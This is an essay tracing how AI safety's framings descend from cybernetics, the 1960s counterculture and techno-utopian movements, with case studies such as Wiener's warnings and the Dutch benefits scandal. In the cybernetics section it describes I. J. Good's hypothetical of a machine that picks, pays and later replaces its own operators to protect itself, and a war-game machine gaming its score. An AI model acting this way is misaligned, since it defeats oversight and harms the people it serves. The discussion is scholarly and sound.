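# How countercultural and techno-utopian traditions shaped the way AI safety frames its problems

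## The field, the four traditions and how an inheritance can be shown

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. It has historically focused on advanced AI and catastrophe, above all on the possibility that a superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task) would pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. The field's first dedicated organisation was founded in 2000, and the field grew into an academic discipline in the mid-2010s. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the field, observes that its way of assessing catastrophic harm has since shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish.

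Many ideas in AI safety are older than the field itself. In 1960, mathematicians were already worrying about machines that follow a badly chosen purpose, and a few years later about machines that design better machines. The belief that tools will do more for humanity than politics, and the hope of outgrowing human biology, also have long histories. These ideas developed in cybernetics, the American counterculture, libertarian techno-optimism and transhumanism. Critics argue that these origins explain what AI safety overlooks. Defenders reply that a danger is no less real because unconventional people noticed it first. Judging between them requires knowing what the field is and what would show that it inherited anything from these traditions.

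### A field with disputed edges

The field's central term is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define it a little more broadly, calling a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a system can behave according to an institution's values and still harm people.

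AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. People disagree about whether its work counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Research on biased algorithms or privacy breaches clearly meets that standard, but they argue that the field often treats such work as marginal.

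Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their argument on how the field describes itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's founding organisations, justified its work by citing the danger of AI systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers post their work, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower idea of AI safety the Catastrophic Conception and find that it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Many researchers would define AI safety as preventing harm if asked, but the narrower definition, preventing catastrophe, is often used to decide whose work and expertise count.

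Some researchers prefer to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in engineered systems, estimating how likely they are and reducing them. That definition would cover both present and future harms. But it would exclude much of the field's founding theory, because that theory didn't come from engineering methods. One example is the argument that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources.

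Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition on two grounds. First, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text it learned from, so separating these harms by severity hides their common cause. Second, a field that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some harms in advance. One objection is that work on catastrophe would then be neglected. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it is the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it won't.

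That reply largely leaves the disagreement unresolved. Ranking projects on merit requires comparing documented harm to known people with an uncertain chance that everyone dies, and the two communities disagree about that comparison. The reply also concerns what the field *should* mean, so it doesn't explain why, historically, a field with a broad name grew up around a narrow fear.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The split is less clean than those figures suggest. The study sorted papers largely by keyword, and 51% of researchers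 with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both sides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the opposition a false binary based on stereotypes of each camp. Outside universities, the term "AI safety" is used even more loosely. Axios, in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), compared it to "election integrity", which everybody supports and each speaker defines differently.

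### Four traditions and two go-betweens

Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, was the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field in a 1948 book, and by 1960 he was warning about machines that carry out the wrong purpose.

The American counterculture of the 1960s had a political wing that marched and organised, and another that put its hopes in tools and in changing people's consciousness. The historian Fred Turner calls this second group the New Communalists. In 1968 Stewart Brand began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them, which listed books and equipment they could use to build their own way of life.

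Libertarian techno-optimists distrust the state and are confident that markets and invention will remove the limits on human life. The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, developed a strong version of this view among the Extropians, a group known for its mailing list.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to surpass human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in a 1957 essay. The Extropians were also transhumanists, so evidence of libertarian techno-optimism's influence is often evidence of transhumanism's influence too, and counting it twice would be a mistake.

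Two younger movements connect this older material with the field. The rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs, studies reasoning and worries about advanced AI. Its best-known writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It has supplied AI safety with recruits, money and a moral case for attending to existential risk, which is roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's outlook to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and say that effective altruism has heavily influenced its course.

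| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1957 | Huxley publishes his essay "Transhumanism" |
| 1960 | Wiener's article on the consequences of automation appears in *Science* |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion" |
| 1968 | Brand launches the *Whole Earth Catalog* |
| 1988 | More and a colleague start *Extropy* |
| 1993 | The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularises the Singularity |
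| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets a technical agenda; the funder Open Philanthropy makes the field a priority |
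| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in AI development; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| 2026 | Calls to slow AI down collide with calls to win a race against China |

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes safety work from 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism and close to techno-utopianism. It describes a separation beginning in about 2013, as the subject entered the mainstream. An account of what AI safety inherited from these traditions therefore has to explain what survived the separation as well as what came before it.

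The four traditions are not the only candidates. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering, and links AI safety's early focus on alignment to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk. These origins don't rule out the four traditions, since a field can take its methods from engineering and its sense of what matters from less conventional sources.

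### One wrong, framed twice

The older traditions are supposed to have left behind framings more than doctrines. A framing is a way of stating a problem that determines what counts as the danger, who must act and what would count as a solution. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a similar account in 1993, in a passage that Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces. In his account, a writer frames a subject by picking out certain features of it and making them prominent, which promotes a particular definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a moral judgment and a remedy.

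From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefits, as *AI Debris* (2026) recounts. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), the system treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and families received wrongful demands to repay benefits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021.

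Told as an alignment failure, the case is one in which the administration wanted to find fraud but got a system whose risk scores also tracked nationality, a poor stand-in for fraud. On this account, the danger is the gap between the objective the designers intended and the one the system optimized. The people who build and test such systems must close that gap with a better objective, better data, and checks that catch errors before anyone receives a letter.

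The same events can also be described as an abuse of power, with a state agency at fault. The agency treated people with a second passport as suspects and made them bear the consequences. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that people in the Netherlands who were scored by fraud-detection models did not know about the scoring and could not see their own results. In this account, the danger is authority that nobody can contest. Parliament, the courts and the families themselves must act, and a solution means compensation, a right of appeal and perhaps no such system at all. South African campaigners went to court on similar grounds over the automated vetting of a relief grant introduced during the pandemic. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government's appeal was still pending in August 2026, when the legal scholar Mark Gaffley described the case in Wits University's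 *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

The two accounts agree on the facts but disagree about a hypothetical case. If the Dutch officials had wanted to target families with dual nationality, a system that did so would have been aligned with their intentions, and the wrong would have been worse. The accounts also disagree about when the problem ends. An engineer can withdraw a faulty model, but *AI Debris* describes years of institutional aftermath after the Dutch system stopped, and warns that an office can keep using a discarded system's categories as informal good practice.

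The power framing also overlooks technical faults. A well-meaning agency, answerable to everyone, can still run a classifier that accuses the wrong people, and a programmer cannot find the fault from a demand for justice alone. Roytburg and Miller report a standing complaint that AI ethics recommendations can be hard to turn into changes to a model. The boundary dispute also applies here, because even the broad Safety Conception leaves out some of the Dutch case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so widening the list of harms would not by itself turn an alignment framing into a political one.

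The same thing happens with states. If advanced AI is seen as a force that may slip out of human control, governments should slow down and cooperate, but if it is seen as a race with China, they should speed up and treat safety rules imposed in advance as roadblocks. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes this contradiction and says that many of the leading players want to believe both narratives.

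### Contact, match and counterfactual

Arguments about the field's ancestry often fail to separate a genealogical claim, that the field descends from certain movements, from a causal one, that this descent explains its present priorities. *Whose Safety?* makes both claims in calling it "no surprise" that a field with roots like AI safety's does not regard discrimination as catastrophic enough to address. Each claim needs evidence, and three tests help to sort it.

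The test of documented contact requires evidence of a link between the older group and the field, such as a founder who belonged to the group, a text that draws on an earlier one, or a donor. The field's early years easily meet this test for transhumanism, and Timelines Wiki lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the period. But contact shows only that ideas could have been passed on, because people often read and meet others without adopting their ideas.

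Similar content is evidence of inheritance only if the match is too specific to be chance. The fear that a creation will turn on its maker is too common to count, since it appears in the Golem of Chełm, *Frankenstein* and the 1920 robot play *R.U.R.* Good's 1965 argument is specific enough. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge's 1993 essay predicted a Singularity, a point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unrecognisable. The essay draws heavily on Good's formulation, as Burden et al. point out, so both the contact and the content are evidence of inheritance.

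The counterfactual, whether the field would have framed the matter this way anyway, is the hardest of the three to establish. If people with no tie to an older movement reach the same view by thinking about the technology, the movement explains little. The legal scholar Richard Posner may be such a case. He discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence in a 2004 book, and Timelines Wiki quotes a later assessment by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that his analysis seemed independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and yet largely consistent with them. But Posner feared machines that become self-aware and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species", whereas the machine in Bostrom's 2003 example turns the Earth into a paperclip factory without rebelling, because it was told to make paperclips and pursues that goal too well. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case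 assessed by an interested party. Still, it suggests that any careful observer may be able to see the danger, while the diagnosis, on which the remedy depends, may owe more to a particular tradition.

In *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of the search for influences in the history of ideas, Hyrkkänen argues that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. If so, the three tests can support a claim of inheritance to varying degrees but cannot prove it. The case is strong when an idea passes all three. Contact alone is only a biographical fact, and a match may be coincidence if there was no contact.

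An apparent inheritance may also be adoption. A real ancestor's ideas reached the field's founders, directly or through others, while they were forming their views, whereas the field discovered an adopted ancestor later and began to cite them because the words fitted. Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) warns of the error this invites, which is using a chance likeness in terminology to credit an old writer with a view on a subject to which they could not have meant to contribute.

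Citations alone don't show whether a writer influenced the field or was recognized later as a precursor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites both Good's paper and Wiener's 1960 article, which is good evidence of the two men's standing in 2025 but not of what anyone was reading in 2000. Good's influence can at least be traced through Vinge. The acknowledgements of Wiener recorded by Timelines Wiki come late. The writer Jonah Sinick noted Wiener's likeness to Yudkowsky in 2013. In 2016, sixteen years after Yudkowsky's institute opened, the researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener with having stated the problem clearly.

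## Cybernetics and the machine with the wrong purpose

Modern scientists had long tried to explain nature without mentioning purposes. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues made purpose a scientific subject again with "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) calls it the founding paper of cybernetics. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. In this limited sense it has a goal, and so does a gun that corrects its aim as it follows a plane. But somebody has to choose the goal, and a machine that reliably reaches its goals will also reach a bad one.

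### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, applied this thought to machines that learn. Wiener thought it was false and dangerous to assume, as many people did, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and that a machine must therefore stay under its maker's control. His evidence was a program that played checkers.

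The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as how many pieces it has and how freely they can move. It adds these up for each possible move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically reviews its past games, finds the weights that would have best fitted the games it won, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, such machines clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them.

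Wiener concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, which is more than the checkers example supports. The program's moves surprised its programmer, but its goal was still to win at checkers, as he intended. The example does show that knowing how a learning machine works isn't enough to predict what it will do, so its makers can't keep it safe by approving each move in advance.

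Wiener's second point was that people who hope to watch the machine and step in may be too late. They can in theory criticise and correct what it does, but it can finish its task long before anyone understands how it went about it. An off switch is useless to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are.

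Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This harm takes months to build up, so even a quite slow machine can do damage faster than news of it reaches somebody who can act.

If nobody can predict the machine or stop it in time, the outcome depends on the purpose it starts with. Wiener illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the words that would stop it. Magic in such stories carries out commands literally, as machines do. People who use a machine they cannot interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

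That advice is conditional, because if people can interrupt a machine and undo its mistakes, it may safely have an imperfect purpose that they correct as they go. Wiener's argument therefore leaves two remedies open, getting the purpose right or keeping the power to intervene.

### Winning on points

Wiener's most topical example was nuclear war. He thought governments might use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what people want for their country, the machine may sacrifice the nation to win on points.

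Suppose the designers of a war game award one point for each enemy base destroyed, and the machine has found two policies.

| Policy | Points | Result for the country |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy all ten enemy bases at once | 10 | Retaliation ruins it |
| Destroy seven bases, then accept a ceasefire | 7 | It survives |

A machine that maximises points picks the first policy without breaking down, miscalculating or rebelling. Its designers wanted a safe country, but they measured safety by destroyed bases and left out their own cities.

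The machine looks for the policy with the highest score, but people want the policy whose results they value most. If the same policy comes top on both measures, nobody will notice that score and value are different things. Harm follows when the policy with the highest score has very low value to people. AI researchers now call such a score a misspecified objective.

The error can stay hidden for a long time. A weak machine might find only policies worth seven points or fewer, and if a higher score always meant a safer country among those, its designers would have good reason to trust it. A better machine then finds the ten-point policy, and the same rules that worked for years produce a disaster. Wiener didn't put it this way, but it follows from his argument that a flawed score can become more dangerous as the machine gets better at raising it.

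The designers could subtract 20 points for the loss of their own cities. The first policy would then score minus 10, and the machine would choose the ceasefire. But this works only because the designers thought of cities. The machine might next find a policy that spares the cities but poisons the farmland. The designers could instead let a general veto any plan, which helps as long as the general understands the plan and has time to read it. Wiener argued that, because machines work so fast, generals may lack both the understanding and the time.

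### From Ashby's amplifier to Good's explosion

Wiener asked what happens when a capable machine has the wrong purpose. Other cyberneticians, including the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, asked how capable a machine could become. In 1948 Ashby finished the homeostat, a device made of four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. According to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*, when a magnet swung too far, switches changed the machine's own settings more or less at random until all four magnets were back within their limits. The machine thus found settings that passed a test Ashby had designed.

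In 1956 he extended this idea to thinking in an essay, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". A notice in TIME's *Science* section compared his amplifier to a bulldozer, whose engine multiplies its driver's muscle power. It also quoted his remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". The difficulty is picking them out. A person who can recognise a good answer, but could never have thought of it, can build a machine that produces possibilities and discards those that fail the test.

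The bulldozer still has a human driver, but in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), machines take over the design of machines, and no person fills that role. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how its successors would work, because machines cleverer than he was would design them.

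Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his reasoning shows only that machines could improve machines, not that they would gain ability faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later machine also designs one twice as fast as itself. If the designs are all equally hard, the waits are two years, one year, six months and so on, and they add up to less than four years however many generations follow. If each design is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes two years, and progress continues without an explosion. If the difficulty grows faster still, progress slows down.

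Good and Wiener also disagreed about whether to rush new technology. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Wiener ended his article by attacking the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better. Anyone who traces AI safety to cybernetics therefore has to specify whose view they mean.

Ashby and Good knew each other as members of the Ratio Club, a group of young British scientists who met from 1949 in the basement of a London hospital. The club served beer at its meetings and did not admit professors. Ashby belonged from the start. Good came as a guest in December 1950 to hear his friend Alan Turing talk about educating a digital computer, and apologised afterwards for being too vociferous. He became the club's twenty-first and last member.

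Ashby and Good were both in the club while Ashby was working on whether a machine could go beyond what its designer had specified. In his 1952 article "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", he tried to show that it could, using random processes to supply what the designer had not. The psychologist W. E. Hick, another member, denied that randomness could be a source of information, and Husbands and Holland describe the debate that followed in the club and in print. A file in the club's archive, catalogued by the Wellcome Collection as *Ashby, W R*, contains an exchange about the article from May 1953. Good gave a talk to the club that October.

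This is good evidence of contact but much weaker evidence of influence. The club kept no detailed records of its meetings, so nobody can say what Good took from the debate. The two ideas also match only in part. Ashby argued that a machine could outdo its designer, which is a premise of an intelligence explosion, but an explosion also requires a loop in which machines design machines.

Good could have found the idea of self-improving machines outside Ashby's work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute and posted on LessWrong as lukeprog, collects early statements of it. In lectures in 1949, John von Neumann described machines that build machines more complex than themselves, and said the process could "become explosive" above a certain threshold. In 1951 Turing, under whom Good had broken codes during the war, predicted that thinking machines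 would soon outstrip people. Good remarked that same year, five years before Ashby's amplifier essay, that a machine would probably match human intellect once it could do its own programming. By 1959 he was using the word "explosion".

Ashby was probably one of several people from whom Good could have learned that machines might surpass their makers, and Good might well have reached his conclusion without Ashby. The evidence linking Good to Vinge is much stronger, because Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It also credits von Neumann with an early use of the word "singularity". The idea of an intelligence explosion thus reached the field from cybernetics through identifiable people and texts.

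### Rediscovery or descent

No such trail connects Wiener's warning to AI safety. The parallels are too close to be explained by a shared subject alone. The purpose that people fail to state fully, the wish granted literally, the switch that nobody presses in time and the operator who no longer understands the machine all reappear in writing on AI safety. But when Sinick pointed out the overlap on LessWrong in 2013, he presented it as a striking discovery, which would be unusual if Wiener were already a well-known source there.

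Muehlhauser's timeline is further evidence of this. It covers 1863 to 1993 and has no entry for Wiener. Muehlhauser credits Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" with the idea that a machine might follow its instructions to a terrible result. The story's robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Wiener's article would have fitted this entry well.

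The list is incomplete, so Wiener's omission from it is limited evidence, and his name does appear in a comment below it. Muehlhauser added the comment the day he posted the list, quoting at length from a 1974 article by Versenyi about Wiener's "slave paradox". Wiener had observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Versenyi concluded that people could make robots perfectly safe only if they knew exactly what their own purposes would be in every future situation. So by 2012 one of Wiener's problems, still credited to him, had reached the head of the field's oldest institute through another writer.

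There is also direct evidence that people came to cybernetic ideas independently. John Bates, who founded the Ratio Club, wanted members who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he found about fifteen among his acquaintances. He later explained that these scientists felt no particular debt to Wiener because the ideas had been common knowledge among biologists who worked with engineers during the war. If so many people could arrive at the idea of feedback without Wiener in the 1940s, it isn't surprising that others arrived at the idea of the misspecified objective without him around 2000. Muehlhauser's reason for studying this history was that it helps show how often people reach these conclusions on their own.

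Ideas that arise independently can still be connected, however. Wiener and Muehlhauser's timeline both refer to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to dominate humanity. Both also treat intelligence as the pursuit of goals. Zhang (2023), in *Cybernetic Environment*, describes how researchers with practical interests left cybernetics early for computer science, robotics and artificial intelligence, and Berberich and Diepold see the cybernetic idea of purpose in reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards. Anyone who studies machines that maximise a reward will eventually ask whether it is the right reward. The field may have inherited this question from cybernetics through computer science, without its researchers having read Wiener.

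On the three tests, Wiener's article closely matches AI safety's framing, early AI safety work had little contact with it, and other people seem to have reached its conclusion independently. Rediscovery is therefore a better explanation than influence, and a shared technical background made rediscovery likely.

Good, whose ideas did reach the field, also came closer than Wiener to one of its characteristic fears, that a machine will defend itself. Wiener's broom never does this, and his off switch fails because the operator learns too late that he should use it. In 1970 Good gave another reason a switch might fail. A superior machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who had no worries about losing their jobs, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wrote that people would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with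 politicians.

### The people around the machine

Berberich and Diepold credit Wiener's 1960 article with an early description of what researchers now call the value alignment problem. They also set aside mass unemployment through automation as a matter for "societal ethics" rather than the ethics of machines, a division Wiener would have found strange.

Wiener wrote in 1947, in the book that named cybernetics, that the new science was already contributing to the concentration of power. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this, but he called that "a very slight hope". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) warned against a "purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines. He also protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to fascists and to strong men in business and government.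 He expected automatic factories to put so many people out of work that the Depression of the 1930s would look mild. He acted on his views after the war by refusing to do any more military research, and most of his colleagues thought him eccentric for it.

These concerns change what counts as a failure. In the bottle factory example of 1960, the victim is the owner, who wanted profit and got bottles. Suppose he corrects the program so that the factory makes only as many bottles as it can sell, and then dismisses all his workers. This solves the problem in the 1960 article, because the machine now does what its owner wants, but the workers' loss of their jobs is still a failure by the standard of the 1950 book.

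Even the fairy tales that Wiener retold had a social side. In "The Monkey's Paw," a father wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation, without admitting responsibility. Wiener used the story to show how literally magic carries out a wish, but a reader of his earlier book might have asked about the machinery and the company.

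This narrowing began before AI safety, so it would be unfair to blame the field for it. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, found that the second edition, from 1954, was more philosophical and less political than the first and omitted some of its blunter remarks. He connected the change with the political climate of the McCarthy years. In his 1960 article, Wiener asked what "we" want for "our country" without asking who "we" are. If the field's founders rediscovered the misspecified objective for themselves, they had none of Wiener's politics to discard. Later, people looking for a forerunner quoted his paragraph about purposes and left out his books. Others have since taken up questions about AI, labour and power, mostly outside AI safety.

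Cybernetics developed another idea that AI safety did not take up. The anthropologist Margaret Mead proposed a "cybernetics of cybernetics", which would study how cyberneticians themselves form part of the systems they describe. This work is usually called second-order cybernetics, after a distinction drawn by the physicist Heinz von Foerster. *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse* (2009) recounts that he separated first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems such as rockets, from second-order cybernetics, which studies the systems that do the observing. People in the communes of the 1960s also read some of this work.

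The people who judge an AI system change as they use it. Officers who trained with the war-game machine for ten years could learn to plan in points, and the army could promote those who scored well. Asked what they wanted for their country, they would then answer that they wanted enemy bases destroyed. The gap between S and V would have closed, but only because the officers had come to want what the machine was built to maximize. A test comparing the machine's choices with the officers' wishes would show no problem.

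*Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies this view to current systems. Much of their training resembles first-order cybernetics, since people or other machines evaluate a model's outputs and nudge them towards a desired state. The thesis rejects the picture of AI as "a closed machine to 'align'" because people adapt to AI while it adapts to them. This mutual adaptation is a problem for any definition of alignment that treats human wishes as fixed, though it is much less clear what an engineer should do about it.

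Defenders of the narrower framing can point to that uncertainty. Researchers can write down the problem of a misspecified objective, build it in miniature and measure it in working AI systems. They can change a score and see whether the machine behaves better. In *Return to Bali*, Böhlen and Sujarwo (2020) sympathise with second-order cybernetics and trace part of the unfairness in today's machine learning to the split between it and first-order cybernetics. Yet they also say that second-order cybernetics had bold ideals but produced few methods for carrying them out, and none as effective as those of first-order cybernetics, which led to robots and artificial intelligence.

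The narrow problem matters politically too. Even a well-meaning government with the full consent of its citizens needs a war machine that won't ruin the country to raise its score. But a solution would serve any government equally well, including one whose orders all come from above. The more faithfully machines carry out the purposes people give them, the more it matters who gives the orders, which was Wiener's other question.

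## The counterculture's choice of tools over politics

By the late 1960s, some of the young Americans leaving the cities for communes were reading Wiener. They distrusted the army, big companies and elected politicians, yet they admired a mathematician whose field had grown out of wartime research. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), Turner set out to explain how that happened. His history bears on AI safety because critics accuse the field of repeating the communes' choice to trust technology and a few capable people and to avoid politics.

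### Two countercultures

In 1964, students marching for free speech at the University of California at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks. They felt the country's leaders were treating them as data, and the computer stood for what they opposed. By the mid-1990s, writers and investors were presenting the computer as the way to a free and equal society. Computers had become smaller and could be networked, but Turner thinks this explains only part of the change, because a networked computer can just as easily tie an employee more closely to a company.

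The rest of his explanation is the split within the counterculture between the New Communalists and the New Left, which organised political parties and marched against the Vietnam War. Between 1967 and 1970, tens of thousands of New Communalists set out to found communes. Their tools included axes and hoes, but also amplifiers, slide projectors and LSD.

Cybernetics gave the counterculture a theory for choosing tools over politics. If a society is a system of messages, people can change it by changing what they tell each other and how they think, without first winning an election. Turner adds that a generation raised under the threat of nuclear war found comfort in the idea of the world as a single pattern of information.

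*From the Electronic Frontier to the Anthropocene* (Turner and Jandrić, 2015) applies the distinction to the internet. A New Communalist asks how the internet connects one person to another, and expects the wider world to improve once people have changed their own surroundings. Someone from the New Left asks how it connects people to institutions, such as the companies that make money from their conversations. Anyone who wants to change those connections has to go through legislatures and regulators.

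Most communes collapsed within a year. Their members had hoped that a shared consciousness would replace rules, but without rules they fell back on the habits they had grown up with. Men ran the meetings while women baked bread and looked after the children, and few communes had any members who weren't white. Giving up formal politics left power in place inside the communes and removed the procedures that people could have used to challenge it.

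The two groups overlapped, and enthusiasm for tools did not by itself make people apolitical. The engineer Lee Felsenstein took part in the Berkeley protests and campaigned against the war, and Turner reports that he also regarded the *Whole Earth Catalog* as a sort of Bible. In 1971 Felsenstein joined Resource One, which aimed to put public computer terminals around the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of its programmers had left the university in protest at the invasion of Cambodia, and they saw a computer network as a way to give power to the public.

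### Brand's network

Stewart Brand's *Catalog* offered fringed deerskin jackets and plans for domes alongside Wiener's writings and the latest Hewlett-Packard calculators. In Turner's account, this mixture let commune members see their projects as equal to advanced engineering and engineers see their circuits as tools for changing minds.

Brand also brought the two groups together in person. In December 1968 he operated a video camera for the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed 3,000 colleagues a computer with a mouse, linked text and documents that several people could edit at once. The Defense Department paid for much of the team's work. Engelbart thought humanity's problems had become too complex for unaided minds and that better machines for thinking would help solve them. The computer scientist Alan Kay helped stock the library at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto by buying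 one copy of every book in Brand's shop.

In 1972 Brand visited Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory for *Rolling Stone* and wrote about a spaceship game its programmers played. He divided computer people into planners, who stood for bureaucrats everywhere, and hackers, who invented things for pleasure. He called the hackers "a mobile new-found elite". As the communes failed, Brand came to argue that computer engineers were the true heirs of the New Communalists.

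He then built new meeting places for them. The Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand* lists the Hackers Conference in 1984, the WELL, an early online discussion system, in 1985, and the Global Business Network, which advised large companies about the future, in 1987. In 1993 Brand and others from this circle helped create *Wired* magazine. Its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, who had edited one of the *Catalog*'s successors, argued that information systems were eroding industrial-age bureaucracies. The magazine also put the Republican politician Newt Gingrich on one of its covers.

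Turner argues that the New Communalists embraced technology and enterprise early on and had already turned away from government, so he rejects the common account that business corrupted these idealists. Gingrich's Republicans disapproved of the hippies' hedonism, but they shared the New Communalists' liking for technically skilled elites, new businesses and a smaller role for traditional government.

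### Hippies, yuppies and the state

Barbrook and Cameron, two academics in London, described the same alliance much more harshly while it was forming. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), they mocked the belief that digital technology would make everybody "both hip and rich". They found that it combined two incompatible predictions. The first was that people would use computer networks to speak freely and share what they made, until big companies and big government lost their power. The second was that the networks would become a marketplace where individuals competed without state interference. Believers could accept both because they thought technology would decide the matter, so they did not have to choose a side.

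Barbrook and Cameron replied that the state had paid for much of this technology. IBM built its first programmable digital computer after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. Government had also built the irrigation systems, highways and universities that made California a pleasant place to start a company.

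Barbrook and Cameron differ from Turner over what happened to the counterculture. In May 1969, Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police to clear protesters from People's Park in Berkeley. In the fighting that followed, one man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron treat the hippies and the New Left as a single movement on one side of that battle, so the later friendship with free-market conservatives looks to them like an astonishing reversal. Turner separates the two groups, so in his account the New Communalists changed much less.

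Turner also explains the ideology differently from Barbrook and Cameron, by following the people and publications that spread it. Barbrook and Cameron explain it by the position of skilled technical workers, who were well paid and had freedom over their hours but worked on short contracts. In their account, an ideology that combined artistic independence with the market made sense of that life. Turner's history has better evidence about the people involved. Barbrook admitted in an interview with Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, though their argument about public money doesn't depend on such research.

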